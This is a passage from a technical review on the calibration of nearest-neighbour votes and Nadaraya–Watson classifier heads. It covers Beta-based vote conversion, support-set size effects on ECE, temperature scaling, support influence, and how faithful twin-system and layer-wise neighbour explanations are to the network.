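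If $p$ were 0.8 for every input, a unanimous vote would be luck, and the calibrated figure for it would still be 80%. If $p$ varies, a unanimous vote is evidence that this particular input has a high $p$. A convenient way to describe the variation is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. The chance of getting $s$ votes out of $k$ is proportional to $p^s(1-p)^{k-s}$. Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, with parameters $s+a$ and $k-s+b$, and its mean is

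$$\frac{s+a}{k+a+b}.$$

This is the calibrated probability for $s$ votes, because it is the average $p$ among all the inputs that receive that vote. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $a=b=1$ and five votes out of five are worth 6/7, or 86%. Other spreads give other answers:

| How $p$ varies over inputs | 3 of 5 votes | 4 of 5 votes | 5 of 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly near 0 or 1 ($a=b=0.1$) | 60% | 79% | 98% |
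| Evenly ($a=b=1$) | 57% | 71% | 86% |
| Mostly near one half ($a=b=5$) | 53% | 60% | 67% |

The raw vote share is nearly calibrated for the task in the top row, where almost every input clearly belongs to one class. With an even spread, its expected calibration error is 8.6%. No single conversion works for every model and dataset, so labelled examples are needed to estimate the right one.

The conversion never changes the label in the table, but it can for a rare class. Suppose a disease has an average probability of 10%, with $a=0.5$ and $b=4.5$. Three votes out of five for "ill" then convert to a probability of only 35%, so the calibrated prediction is "healthy" even though the majority voted "ill".

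The formula assumes two possible outcomes, a Beta-shaped spread, independent labels, and the same $p$ for the input and all its neighbours. Real neighbours lie at different places, so their probabilities differ somewhat. Su, Chipman and Zhu (2008), in *On the Underestimation of Model Uncertainty by Bayesian K-nearest Neighbors*, tested a more elaborate Bayesian method, which averages over different numbers of neighbours, $k$. They drew 100 training sets of 250 points each from a known distribution and compared the method's 95% intervals with how much its estimates varied between training sets. The intervals were about half as long as they should have been. Su and colleagues think this is because the method allows for uncertainty about the number of neighbours but not about where they lie. Refitting an ordinary nearest-neighbour model on resampled training data estimated the uncertainty better.

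### The cost of more neighbours

Using more neighbours makes the sample larger, but each additional neighbour is further from the input than the last, and its label is less relevant. When $k$ equals the size of the training set, each class's vote share is its overall proportion in that set, whatever the input.

Chen and Shah therefore need an upper limit on $k$ as well as a lower one. In their simplest example, the points are spread evenly along a line and the probability changes smoothly. The best $k$ then grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For 45,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is about 1,300 neighbours, far too many for anyone to look through.

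The problem gets worse as the number of dimensions $d$ grows, because the distance to the k-th neighbour grows like $(k/n)^{1/d}$. If 45,000 points are scattered evenly in a square with sides of length 1, a smaller square that contains five of them on average has sides of length 0.01. In a 20-dimensional cube, the corresponding smaller cube has sides of length 0.63, so even the five nearest points aren't close. Embeddings are usually less spread out than this because their coordinates are correlated, and Friedman notes that the problem depends on the effective number of dimensions.

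Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, work out the trade-off for embeddings with two classes. They prove that the error rate of a nearest-neighbour vote exceeds the lowest possible error rate by at most something of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}+L\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}+\sqrt[4]{\mathcal{L}}.$$

The $1/\sqrt{k}$ term is the sampling noise, which falls as $k$ grows. The middle term is the error from using distant neighbours, which rises with $k$ and with $L$, a measure of how steeply the class probability changes across the embedding. The last term doesn't depend on $k$. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the mean squared error of predicting the true class probabilities from the embedding, for example with a logistic layer. If the embedding has lost relevant information, using more neighbours won't recover it.

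Distant neighbours distort probability estimates more than predicted labels, so the best $k$ for one can be very bad for the other. Friedman showed this in a simulation where each example has 20 features, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The label depends only on whether the first feature is above one half, so the true probability of each label is always 0 or 1.

| Training examples | Best k for probabilities | Mean squared error of the probability | Best k for labels | Wrong labels |
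|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.165 | 57 | 16.5% |
| 1,600 | 15 | 0.108 | 773 | 3.9% |
| 12,800 | 17 | 0.083 | 7,953 | 1.3% |

With 128 times as much data, the error in the probabilities only halves, while the share of wrong labels falls by a factor of almost 13. The most accurate labels come from a vote over more than half the training set, which gives a probability far from 0 or 1 but reliably on the correct side of one half.

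Bias and variance affect the error in a probability differently from the error in a label. The squared error of a probability is its squared bias plus its variance, while the chance of picking the worse label depends on how many standard deviations separate the average estimate from one half. Suppose the true probability is 0.8. An estimate that averages 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a squared error of 0.025, and one that averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.15 has a squared error of 0.0225. The unbiased estimate is therefore better as a probability, but it falls below one half, and so picks the worse label, about 2.3% of the time (assuming a normal distribution), compared with 0.1% for the biased one.

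The advantage for labels disappears when the classes are unequal. Friedman repeated the simulation with one class three times as common as the other. With 12,800 examples, the lowest achievable share of wrong labels rose from 1.3% to 10.5%, and the best $k$ fell to 9. Averages over many neighbours approached 0.75 instead of 0.5, so they mislabelled many examples of the rarer class. Subtracting 0.25 from every estimate reduced the error to 1.6%, with 4,400 neighbours.

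Friedman designed this example to be hard for nearest neighbours by making 19 of the 20 features irrelevant. A trained network should discard most of the irrelevant information, so a good embedding shouldn't require thousands of neighbours.

One compromise is to vary $k$. In *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification*, Balsubramani, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019) choose it separately for each input, using more neighbours where the labels are noisy. An explanation could likewise show three examples for an easy photograph and thirty for a confusing one. This would help with the label, but three neighbours with the same label would still be a poor basis for estimating a probability.

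### Classes with no votes

A class that doesn't appear among the top-k neighbours gets a probability of zero, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model can be infinite. This happens easily even with few classes. If a label has a true probability of 5%, it is missing from 77% of samples of size five.

The predicted label hardly suffers, but the logarithmic loss is also infinite if the true class had probability zero on even one input.

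Language models face this problem on a large scale, since they have to assign a probability to every possible next word. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a model that looks up the 1,024 most similar passages in a store of 103 million and gives each next word a weight that decreases with distance. The vocabulary has about 250,000 words, so the neighbours give zero to more than 99% of it. The final probability is a mixture of the neighbours' and that of an ordinary language model:

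$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x).$$

A value of $\lambda=0.25$ worked best on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity, a measure of error based on the logarithmic loss, fell from 18.65 to 16.12. At this value, a word that none of the 1,024 neighbours supports keeps three quarters of the probability that the ordinary model gave it. Mixing estimates to avoid zero probabilities is older than neural language models. *Generalizing and Hybridizing Count-based and Neural Language Models* (2016) describes how models based on word counts mix in statistics from shorter phrases, because a phrase that never occurred in the training text would otherwise have probability zero.

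The mixture is a much weaker explanation, though, because three quarters of the weight now comes from a network that the retrieved passages don't explain.

One can instead add a small count $a$ to every class, which extends the Beta formula to $(s+a)/(k+Ca)$ for $C$ classes. The result depends heavily on $a$ when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, five unanimous votes give a probability of 0.6% if $a=1$ and 83% if $a=0.001$.

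### Neighbours from the training set

The calculations so far assume that a neighbour's label is as uncertain as the input's. This assumption can fail for neighbours from the training set, because training adjusted the network's embedding to fit their labels.

Suppose that 10% of the animals that look like cats in a certain kind of photograph are really lynxes. A network that has fitted its training labels almost perfectly will have placed the training lynxes of this kind near the other lynxes, perhaps by memorising irrelevant details of each photograph. That leaves only cats near a new lynx of this kind, so all five of its neighbours are cats. The vote share for "cat" is 100% on photographs like this, but the label is right only 90% of the time.

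Using more neighbours doesn't help, since the nearest 500 would be cats too. The size of the effect should depend on how much better the network fits its training examples than new ones. One could measure the effect by embedding held-out examples and comparing their votes with those of the training examples at the same $k$.

The same problem affects attempts to correct the vote share. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, warn that fitting a correction on the classifier's training data can make its calibration look better than it is. The convergence proof in *Taking a Step Back with KCal* avoids this by summing over a separate calibration set, and its bound depends on how many examples of the rarest class that set contains. A system could also use training neighbours to illustrate the label and held-out neighbours to supply the probability.

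### Calibrated but uninformative

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A vote share can be calibrated by replacing each possible value with the fraction of held-out inputs with that share that have the predicted label. If 86% of the held-out inputs with a unanimous vote have the predicted label, a unanimous vote is reported as 86%.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common kinds of input. One has a positive label 90% of the time and the other 10%. A model that predicts 50% for every input is perfectly calibrated, since half of the inputs are positive, but its predictions don't help identify which ones. A vote over the entire training set has the same defect.

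For two classes and squared error, they separate the problems as follows:

$$\text{mean of }(Y-S)^2=\underbrace{\text{mean of }(S-C)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{\text{mean of }(Q-C)^2}_{\text{lost information}}+\underbrace{\text{mean of }Q(1-Q)}_{\text{chance}}.$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome (0 or 1), $S$ is the model's score, $C$ is the observed frequency among inputs with that score, and $Q$ is the true probability given everything known about the input. The middle term on the right is the information lost by reducing the input to a score, and the last term is randomness that no model could remove. A correction applied to the score can reduce only the first term, the miscalibration.

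With five neighbours and $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the raw vote share has an expected squared error of 0.200, of which 0.167 is unavoidable. Of the remaining 0.033, miscalibration accounts for 0.0095 and lost information for 0.0238. Perfect recalibration would therefore remove less than a third of the avoidable error. The rest would remain because five votes are too few to distinguish an input with $p=0.8$ from one with $p=0.95$.

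Smaller groups of examples preserve more information but make each frequency harder to estimate. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with decision trees. A tree that puts all examples in one group has no calibration loss and an information loss of 0.15. A finer tree reduces the information loss to 0.12 but has a calibration loss of 0.29, so it does worse overall. Choosing the number of neighbours, $k$, involves the same compromise.

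The vote share also discards information that the neighbours contain. *Refinement as a Service* (2026) points out that two signals can carry different information and still receive the same calibrated number. Five neighbours labelled "cat" count as five votes out of five whether they are very close to the input or far from it. If the vote is right 98% of the time when they are close and 74% when they are far, and both cases are equally common, the calibrated value for a unanimous vote is 86%. That value is correct on average but off by 12 points for each input with a unanimous vote. Correcting the vote share, or rescaling it as temperature scaling does with a network's scores, can't separate the two cases, but a score that also uses the distances can.

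## The Nadaraya-Watson head: calibration with small support sets

Wang and Sabuncu (2022 preprint; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023) measured how a weighted-average classifier's calibration changes as it averages over fewer examples. They fixed their small support sets in advance, so their results are only indirect evidence about top-k neighbours.

The head of a classifier is its last step, which turns an embedding into class probabilities. In an ordinary network this is a linear layer followed by a softmax. The Nadaraya–Watson head has no parameters to learn. It computes the DWAC's sum over a support set $S$, with plain distances instead of squared ones:

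$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}\exp\!\big(-\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|_2/\tau\big)\,\mathbb{1}[y_i=c]}{\sum_{i\in S}\exp\!\big(-\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|_2/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how fast the weights fall, and Wang and Sabuncu set it to 1.

### Four kinds of support set

In most of the experiments, each training image is compared with its own random support set of ten images, which has to include the image's class. Nothing in the head depends on those particular ten, so one can swap in a different support set after training and leave the network alone. Wang and Sabuncu tried four:

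- **Full:** the whole training set.
- **Random:** $k$ training images per class, drawn at random.
- **Cluster:** $k$ cluster centres per class, computed from the embeddings. With $k=1$ the centre is the average embedding of the class, which usually matches no real image.
- **Closest cluster:** the real training images nearest to those centres.

Here $k$ is the number of examples per class. With $k = 1$ on a dataset of 200 bird species, the support set is the same 200 images for every input. A list of the nearest neighbours keeps the largest terms of the sum, while a fixed set drops most of them and may contain nothing close to the input. But a fixed set includes every class, so no class gets a probability of zero. With one image per species, every species would get one vote, so only the distances can distinguish them.

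With one centre $m_c$ per class, the head is almost an ordinary linear head, but the match is inexact because it uses plain distances instead of squared ones. Squared distances would expand to $\|f(x)\|^2-2\,m_c\cdot f(x)+\|m_c\|^2$. The first term is the same for every class and would cancel in the softmax, leaving a linear layer with weights $2m_c$ and bias $-\|m_c\|^2$.

A reduced set can keep the predicted label but change its probability. Suppose the training set has three cats at distances 1, 3 and 5 from a photograph, and three lynxes at 4, 5 and 6. The full sum gives "cat" a probability of 0.94. Keeping only the middle cat and the middle lynx gives 0.88, and keeping only the closest cat and the middle lynx gives 0.98.

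### Results with one image per class

Four of the five datasets require fine distinctions among 200 species of bird, 120 breeds of dog, 102 kinds of flower and 100 models of aircraft, respectively. They have between 2,040 and 12,000 training images each. The fifth, CIFAR-100, has 50,000 images of more varied things. The table compares the full training set with one real image per class, the one closest to the class centre. The figures are averages over three training runs.

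| Dataset | Network | Error, full set | Error, one per class | ECE, full set | ECE, one per class | ECE, ordinary head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-200 | DenseNet-121 | 43.3% | 43.7% | 8.0% | 10.2% | 17.7% |
| Bird-200 | ResNet-18 | 47.0% | 47.8% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 20.2% |
| Dog-120 | DenseNet-121 | 33.1% | 34.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 12.7% |
| Dog-120 | ResNet-18 | 38.1% | 39.0% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 16.0% |
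| Aircraft-100 | DenseNet-121 | 42.3% | 43.0% | 8.2% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| Aircraft-100 | ResNet-18 | 39.9% | 40.0% | 9.2% | 11.7% | 24.6% |
| Flower-102 | DenseNet-121 | 44.3% | 44.6% | 21.4% | 22.1% | 26.8% |
| Flower-102 | ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 43.7% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 24.8% | 24.8% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 27.6% | 27.8% | 17.7% | 19.5% | 15.4% |

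With the smaller support set, the error rises by less than one point in all ten rows, but the ECE rises by 0.5 to 4.6 points. On Bird-200 with DenseNet-121, shrinking the support set from 5,794 images to 200 raises the error by 0.4 points and the ECE from 8.0% to 10.2%.

Some of these rises could be noise, because the ECE typically varies by about a point between training runs. On Dog-120 with ResNet-18, it rises only from 4.3% to 4.8%, and cluster centres did slightly better than the full set, at 4.0%. With DenseNet-121, the ECE on Dog-120 nearly doubles, and Wang and Sabuncu don't explain the difference. On Flower-102, the ECE is already around 20% with the full set, and reducing the set adds at most one point.

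The choice of images affects the accuracy of the labels much more than calibration. On Dog-120 with ResNet-18, replacing one random image per class with the most central one lowers the error from 45.3% to 39.0%, but the ECE only from 5.6% to 4.8%. Using the central image lowers the error in all ten cases, while it changes the ECE by at most 1.5 points and raises it in four cases.

Using more examples per class generally helps. On iNaturalist, a set of 500,000 photographs of 10,000 species, ten cluster centres per class gave an ECE of 13.4% and an error of 42.5%, while one centre per class gave an ECE of 16.7% and an error of 43.1%.

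Wang and Sabuncu don't report how often the full and reduced support sets give the same label, or how much the probabilities for individual photographs differ between them. With error rates of 43.3% and 43.7%, the predictions could disagree on up to 87% of the birds, although the real figure must be far lower because both sets use the same embedding.

### The comparison with an ordinary head

On the four fine-grained datasets, the Nadaraya–Watson head has a lower ECE than the ordinary head even with one image per class. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary head is better calibrated than every version of the Nadaraya–Watson head, including the one that uses the full set.

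Wang and Sabuncu suggest that their head does better on classes that look alike. An image then lies at similar distances from several classes, which spreads out the probability. A linear layer may be better suited to varied classes like those in CIFAR-100. This explanation is plausible for birds and dogs, but flowers also look alike, and the head is badly calibrated on them.

The two heads were also trained differently. The networks with an ordinary head trained for 200 passes through the data, with an initial learning rate of 0.1. Those with the Nadaraya–Watson head trained for 40,000 steps, with an initial learning rate of 0.001. On Bird-200, that is about 28 passes, not counting the support images. These differences could explain part of the calibration gap. They don't affect the comparison between support sets, which uses the same network each time.

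All the networks started from random weights, which helps explain why they misclassify almost half of the birds. A small support set could affect a more accurate network differently.

### Temperature scaling

We have little reason to expect $\tau=1$ to be right at test time. Suppose a photograph is 5 units closer to the image of its own species than to every other image. Its species gets a probability of 0.94 against nine other images, as in training, but only 0.43 against 199.

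Temperature scaling, the correction that Guo and colleagues applied to ordinary networks, chooses a better value of $\tau$ after training. The head then divides every distance by this new $\tau$. Wang and Sabuncu tried 100 values between 0.5 and 3 and kept the one with the lowest logarithmic loss on validation data. If the class centres for cat, lynx and dog are at distances 2, 3 and 4, the probability of "cat" is 0.67 at $\tau=1$, 0.51 at $\tau=2$ and 0.87 at $\tau=0.5$.

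Changing the temperature $\tau$ can change the predicted label only when there are several examples per class, because with one per class the closest class always wins. For example, one cat at distance 1 loses to three lynxes at distance 2 when $\tau=1$, but wins when $\tau=0.5$, because a lower temperature gives the nearest example a larger share of the weight.

Wang and Sabuncu reported temperature scaling for ResNet-18 with one cluster centre per class. The ECEs were:

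| Dataset | Ordinary head | Ordinary head, scaled | One centre per class | One centre per class, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-200 | 20.2% | 2.7% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| Dog-120 | 16.0% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| Flower-102 | 22.3% | 4.4% | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| Aircraft-100 | 24.6% | 4.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% |

After scaling, most of the Nadaraya–Watson head's advantage is gone, and on Aircraft-100 the ordinary head has the lower ECE.

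The results also suggest that a small set of examples can provide calibrated probabilities. On Bird-200, 200 centres with a fitted temperature have an ECE of 2.5%, compared with 3.3% for the unscaled full training set. A comparison with the scaled full set would be more useful, but Wang and Sabuncu don't report its ECE. They also don't report the ECE for scaled sets of real images, and a centre is an average that can't be viewed as an image.

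This repair would only partly work for retrieved neighbours. A set with one example per class always contains competitors, so the temperature $\tau$ can raise or lower the winner's probability. But if five retrieved neighbours are all cats, "cat" gets a probability of 1 at every temperature. That is harmless if unanimous neighbours are almost always right, which may be why Karpusha and colleagues got good results from a fitted constant. If they are right only 86% of the time, no value of $\tau$ can correct the probability, and the correction has to apply to the final score instead of the distances.

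Wang and Sabuncu also tried label smoothing, which lowers the correct class's training target from 1 to slightly over 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other classes. With one centre per class, this reduced the ECE to between 2.0% and 3.6% on the four datasets. Unlike temperature scaling, label smoothing requires retraining and can change the predicted labels. On Aircraft-100, the error rose from 39.9% to 45.8%.

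### Support influence

Because the prediction is a sum, one can calculate exactly what happens when a single example leaves the support set. Wang and Sabuncu call the resulting change in logarithmic loss the support influence. For an example $s$ with weight $w$ (its share of the total) and label $y_s$, and an input whose true label $y$ has probability $p_y$, it is

$$I(s)=\log\frac{p_y\,(1-w)}{p_y-w\,\mathbb{1}[y_s=y]}.$$

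A positive value means the example helped. Suppose the input is a cat and "cat" has a probability of 0.8. Removing a cat with a weight of 0.3 lowers this probability to 0.71, so the cat's influence is 0.11. Removing a lynx with a weight of 0.15 instead raises it to 0.94, so the lynx's influence is −0.16.

The calculation requires the true label, so it is useful for diagnosing errors but not for explaining a new prediction. In one example from the paper, the network mistakes a barbeton daisy for a sunflower. The most harmful support images resemble the query in shape and colour, while the most helpful ones are daisies of other colours, which suggests that the network relied too much on colour.

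Wang and Sabuncu prove that ranking examples by influence gives the same order as ranking them by weight within the correct class, and the reverse order within the wrong classes. The influence measure therefore gives the size of each example's effect but identifies no examples that the weights would miss. It also does not account for the removed image's role in training the embedding, so retraining without that image could have a different effect.

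The formula fails for the smallest support sets. If the set has only one cat, removing it reduces the probability of "cat" to zero and makes the influence infinite. Wang and Sabuncu use the full training set for this part of their work.

### Retrieving neighbours for each input

In one test, Wang and Sabuncu retrieved the ten training images closest to each query, not to make predictions but to count how many had the query's true label. The share was higher with their head than in the embedding of an ordinary network. This is some evidence that training on distances gives better neighbours, but the test compared the neighbours' labels with the query's true label, not the one the model predicts.

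Later papers predict from retrieved neighbours, but they measure accuracy or ranking, not calibration. *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head* (Wang, Nguyen and Sabuncu, 2023) tests the same head on data from places or times outside the training set, such as tissue scans from a new hospital. In an appendix, it replaces a support set of more than 1,000 images with each input's 20 nearest neighbours. Accuracy at detecting tumours rose from 72.0% to 72.5%, and the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) for melanoma from 61.9% to 64.2%.

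Wang and colleagues warn that retrieved neighbours give less stable results, possibly because 20 images may not include every class. Their figures support this for only one of their training methods. When each training support set was restricted to images from a single hospital, using retrieved neighbours increased the standard deviation of tumour accuracy between runs from 2.7 to 10.3 points. Without that restriction, using them reduced it from 6.7 to 3.2.

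The number 20 comes from earlier work that applies the same kind of sum to a network with an ordinary head. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) computes Gaussian weights over a few nearest neighbours and compares the resulting labels with the network's own. The labels agreed on 97.5% of CIFAR-100 test images. The images on which they disagreed were, on average, at about the 95th percentile of estimated uncertainty, as one would expect if mixed neighbourhoods cause the disagreements. The high agreement is not very surprising, because the method measures distance between the network's class scores, and the largest score determines the network's label.

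For tables of data, Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Soft Nearest Neighbor Classifiers for Intelligible Tabular Machine Learning*, trained a transformer that reads a whole training set and predicts by weighting its labels. They then kept only the examples with the most weight for each input. They describe this as following Wang and Sabuncu, although Wang and Sabuncu's small sets were fixed. Performance on 30 small datasets fell steadily. Their measure was AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one:

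| Examples kept | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 |
| 5 | 0.846 |
| 10 | 0.861 |
| All | 0.880 |

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a correction that preserves the order can't recover the loss.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, found a smaller loss when they measured accuracy. On 55 two-class datasets, an equal vote of five neighbours was right 81.3% of the time, against 82.8% when they tuned the number of neighbours for each dataset and 82.9% for a Gaussian sum over all the training examples.

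They also measured how widely the Gaussian sum spreads its weight, by computing how many equally weighted examples would have the same entropy. This number was 37% of the training set at the default kernel width and 29% after tuning, yet accuracy rose only from 82.81% to 82.87%. Changing the kernel width can thus redistribute much of the weight, and so change the probabilities, with little effect on accuracy. Miftachov and colleagues call this tuning "calibration", but they chose the width by cross-validation and did not compare probabilities with outcomes.

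## Neighbours retrieved afterwards for an ordinary neural network

DWACs and Nadaraya–Watson heads compute their predictions from training examples, so an input's nearest neighbours are part of the calculation. An ordinary network predicts using only its trained weights. If someone retrieves the five nearest training images afterwards, the vote among their labels is the output of a second model, which is not guaranteed to match the network's prediction.

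In their survey, Keane and Kenny distinguish transparency, which explains how a system reached its answer, from justification, which gives evidence that the answer is good. Neighbours retrieved afterwards provide justification. They can still be more or less faithful to the network, and most work on them has tried to raise their label agreement with it.

### Twin-systems

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, pair a network that makes the predictions with a separate nearest-neighbour search that supplies examples from the same training data. For the examples to explain the predictions, the search has to weight features as the network does. If a network predicts house prices mostly from location, a search that gives floor space equal weight will find the wrong houses.

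Their solution is to search by each feature's contribution to the output instead of by the feature itself. In a linear model with features $x_i$, weights $w_i$ and score $\sum_i x_i w_i + b$, the contribution of feature $i$ is

$$c_i = x_i w_i.$$

When examples are compared by how much each feature contributes to the prediction, a feature with a weight near zero hardly affects which examples count as close. A network with hidden layers has no single weight per feature, so Kenny and Keane estimate the contributions with existing attribution methods. The most successful was DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with a reference state and passes the difference in output back to the features. They compute each example's contributions towards the class that the network predicts for it, for the query and every training example, and then run an ordinary nearest-neighbour search on the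 contribution vectors.

The table compares the label agreement of a plain search on the features with that of a search on DeepLIFT contributions. The first seven datasets are tabular. For the images, the features are activations in a late layer of the network.

| Dataset | Output layer | Neighbours | Agreement, plain | Agreement, contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 | softmax | 5 | 81.2% | 100.0% |
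| Thyroid disease | softmax | 5 | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Nursery | softmax | 1 | 79.0% | 100.0% |
| Adult Income | sigmoid | 1 | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Credit default | sigmoid | 1 | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| Bank marketing | sigmoid | 10 | 93.6% | 96.7% |
| Breast cancer | sigmoid | 2 | 89.5% | 98.3% |
| MNIST | softmax | 1 | 99.62% | 99.99% |
| Fashion MNIST | softmax | 1 | 95.17% | 99.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 128 features | softmax | 1 | 81.07% | 99.72% |
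| CIFAR-10, 1,000 features | softmax | 1 | 78.32% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained features | softmax | 1 | 70.48% | 98.38% |

On the tabular data, the contribution searches averaged 97.9% to 99.0%, depending on the attribution method. Older methods that give each feature one weight for the whole dataset averaged 94% to 95%, a linear model fitted around each query averaged 93.3%, and the plain search averaged 91.1%. Computing the contributions for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images took under two hours on a laptop, and finding the neighbours of a new image then took less than 0.05 seconds.

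### Why the agreement is so high

Two features of the test raise these scores. First, before running the search, Kenny and Keane removed every training example that the network misclassifies. Each remaining example's label therefore matches the network's prediction for it, and the search can't return the examples most likely to contradict the network.

Removing the misclassified examples probably matters a great deal on Adult Income, where a typical network gets about 15% of cases wrong. Card and colleagues' DWAC kept all its training examples, and its nearest neighbour had the full model's label 85% of the time on that dataset. In Kenny and Keane's test, even the plain search reached 98.7%. The two experiments used different networks, so this isn't a clean comparison. Kenny and Keane mention that agreement was lower with the misclassified examples left in, though the ranking of the methods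 barely changed. They don't give the lower figures, which someone using the method would need because the examples were removed only for the test.

The second is that the contributions depend on the predicted class. Suppose a network has two features, and "cat" has weights (2, 0) while "lynx" has (0, 2). A query with features (1.1, 0.9) scores 2.2 for cat and 1.8 for lynx. A training image with features (0.9, 1.1) is close to the query, at a distance of 0.28, but the network predicts "lynx" for it. Their contribution vectors are (2.2, 0) and (0, 2.2), which are 3.1 apart. A much clearer cat with features (2.0, 0.5) is 0.98 from the query by features and 1.8 by contributions, so it becomes the nearest neighbour when contributions are compared. The first two images are far apart by contributions because they fall on either side of the boundary and each vector is computed for the class the network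 predicts.

The table is consistent with this. A network with a sigmoid output has only one output score, so all contributions refer to that score whatever the prediction. Agreement is between 96.7% and 99.1% on those four datasets, and 100.0% on all three tabular datasets with a softmax. Kenny and Keane noticed the difference and suggested that the extra weights in a softmax layer separate the classes more sharply. One could easily check how much of the agreement comes from the predicted class alone by giving the plain search that class as an additional feature.

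The neighbours can still be good explanations. The network has already made its prediction when someone asks for an explanation, so it is reasonable to use that prediction to choose examples. But a search that does so can't provide much independent evidence that the neighbours lead to the prediction. *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), a doctoral thesis on twin-systems, describes their neighbours as having the highest fidelity of the methods it compares. The 2019 results support a narrower claim, about labels only. They include no probabilities, and all the image tests used a single neighbour, whose vote share is always 100%.

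### Which layer to search

The simplest alternative is to search directly on a layer's activations, which leaves only the layer and the distance to choose. Yadav and Chaudhuri measured label agreement at several layers of two networks, using cosine similarity, the single nearest training image and 1,000 test images per dataset. On MNIST, agreement rose from 0.962 after the first layer to 0.998 at the last. On CIFAR-10, with a type of network called a Wide-ResNet, it rose much further:

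| Layer of the CIFAR-10 network | Label agreement |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.328 |
| After the third block | 0.756 |
| After average pooling | 0.877 |
| Final fully connected layer | 0.881 |

The last two figures differ by four images out of 1,000, so either layer would work. The MNIST figures are weak evidence about the network, because handwritten digits that look alike are usually the same digit. Even the first layer, which has done hardly any processing, gives 96% agreement.

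Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that as agreement approaches 1 on a large sample, the nearest-neighbour classifier and the network have approximately the same decision boundary. That holds only for inputs like those in the sample. On CIFAR-10 it doesn't hold even for those inputs, since 119 of the 1,000 test images have a nearest neighbour whose label differs from the network's prediction. A DWAC's nearest neighbour gave the full model's label on 96% of CIFAR-10 images. The DWAC's design may not explain the difference, because the networks and their training differed too, and Yadav and Chaudhuri don't report how accurate their network was.

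In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) looked for the nearest training images at each of the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet-18, a standard image network. They gave each neighbour an equal vote and compared the vote's accuracy with the network's. On CIFAR-10 the vote was about as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19, but clearly less accurate at layer 15, where the neighbours often came from several classes. On MNIST the vote was more accurate than the network at nearly every layer, and on Fashion MNIST at many of them. The middle layers gave the best results on both datasets. The number of neighbours mattered much less than the layer, and Dong and colleagues recommend ten for CIFAR-10.

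Yadav and Chaudhuri found that the last layer works best for MNIST, while Dong and colleagues found that a middle layer does. They used different networks, but the results would be compatible even for the same network, because Yadav and Chaudhuri measured agreement with the network's predictions and Dong and colleagues measured agreement with the true labels. Dong and colleagues also don't describe any separate data for choosing the layer. If someone picks the best of 20 layers by test accuracy, the accuracy they report for it will be somewhat too high.

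The choice of layer also changes what the examples look like. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the first layers returned images with similar colours and textures, often the same blue and white. The middle layers returned cars with a similar front, and the deepest returned some vehicles that looked quite unlike the query. Dong and colleagues infer how the network classifies from the properties the neighbours share. For instance, six of the ten neighbours at layer 14 were blue, and they conclude that colour contributes to the classification but matters less than structure. The neighbours can suggest this but not establish it, because a layer can encode colour without the later layers using it. Testing it would require changing the car's colour in the photograph and checking whether the prediction changes.

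### More accurate than the network, or less

If the neighbours are more accurate than the network, they must vote for the right answer on some digits that the network gets wrong. For those digits, the neighbours are evidence against the network's output. This could be very useful to someone looking for errors, but it doesn't explain why the network made them. The higher accuracy is therefore a drawback in an explanation of the network, although Dong and colleagues present it as a sign that the explanations have no downside.

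Dong and colleagues' algorithm avoids the conflict by returning the neighbours' label as the prediction. The ten examples then fully account for the vote, and the network only produces the embedding. Boström had done the same with random forests, predicting with the shortened sum instead of the forest. Anyone who keeps using the network's own label needs to know how often it matches the neighbours' label. Dong and colleagues don't report this rate or compare vote shares with the network's probabilities.

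A second model can also match the network closely but predict the true values much less accurately. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tested this with linear models trained to imitate networks that predict a number. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linear imitation had an $R^2$ (the share of variance a model accounts for) of 0.92 against the network's output but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network had an $R^2$ of 0.87 against the actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on them, without the network, reached 0.78.

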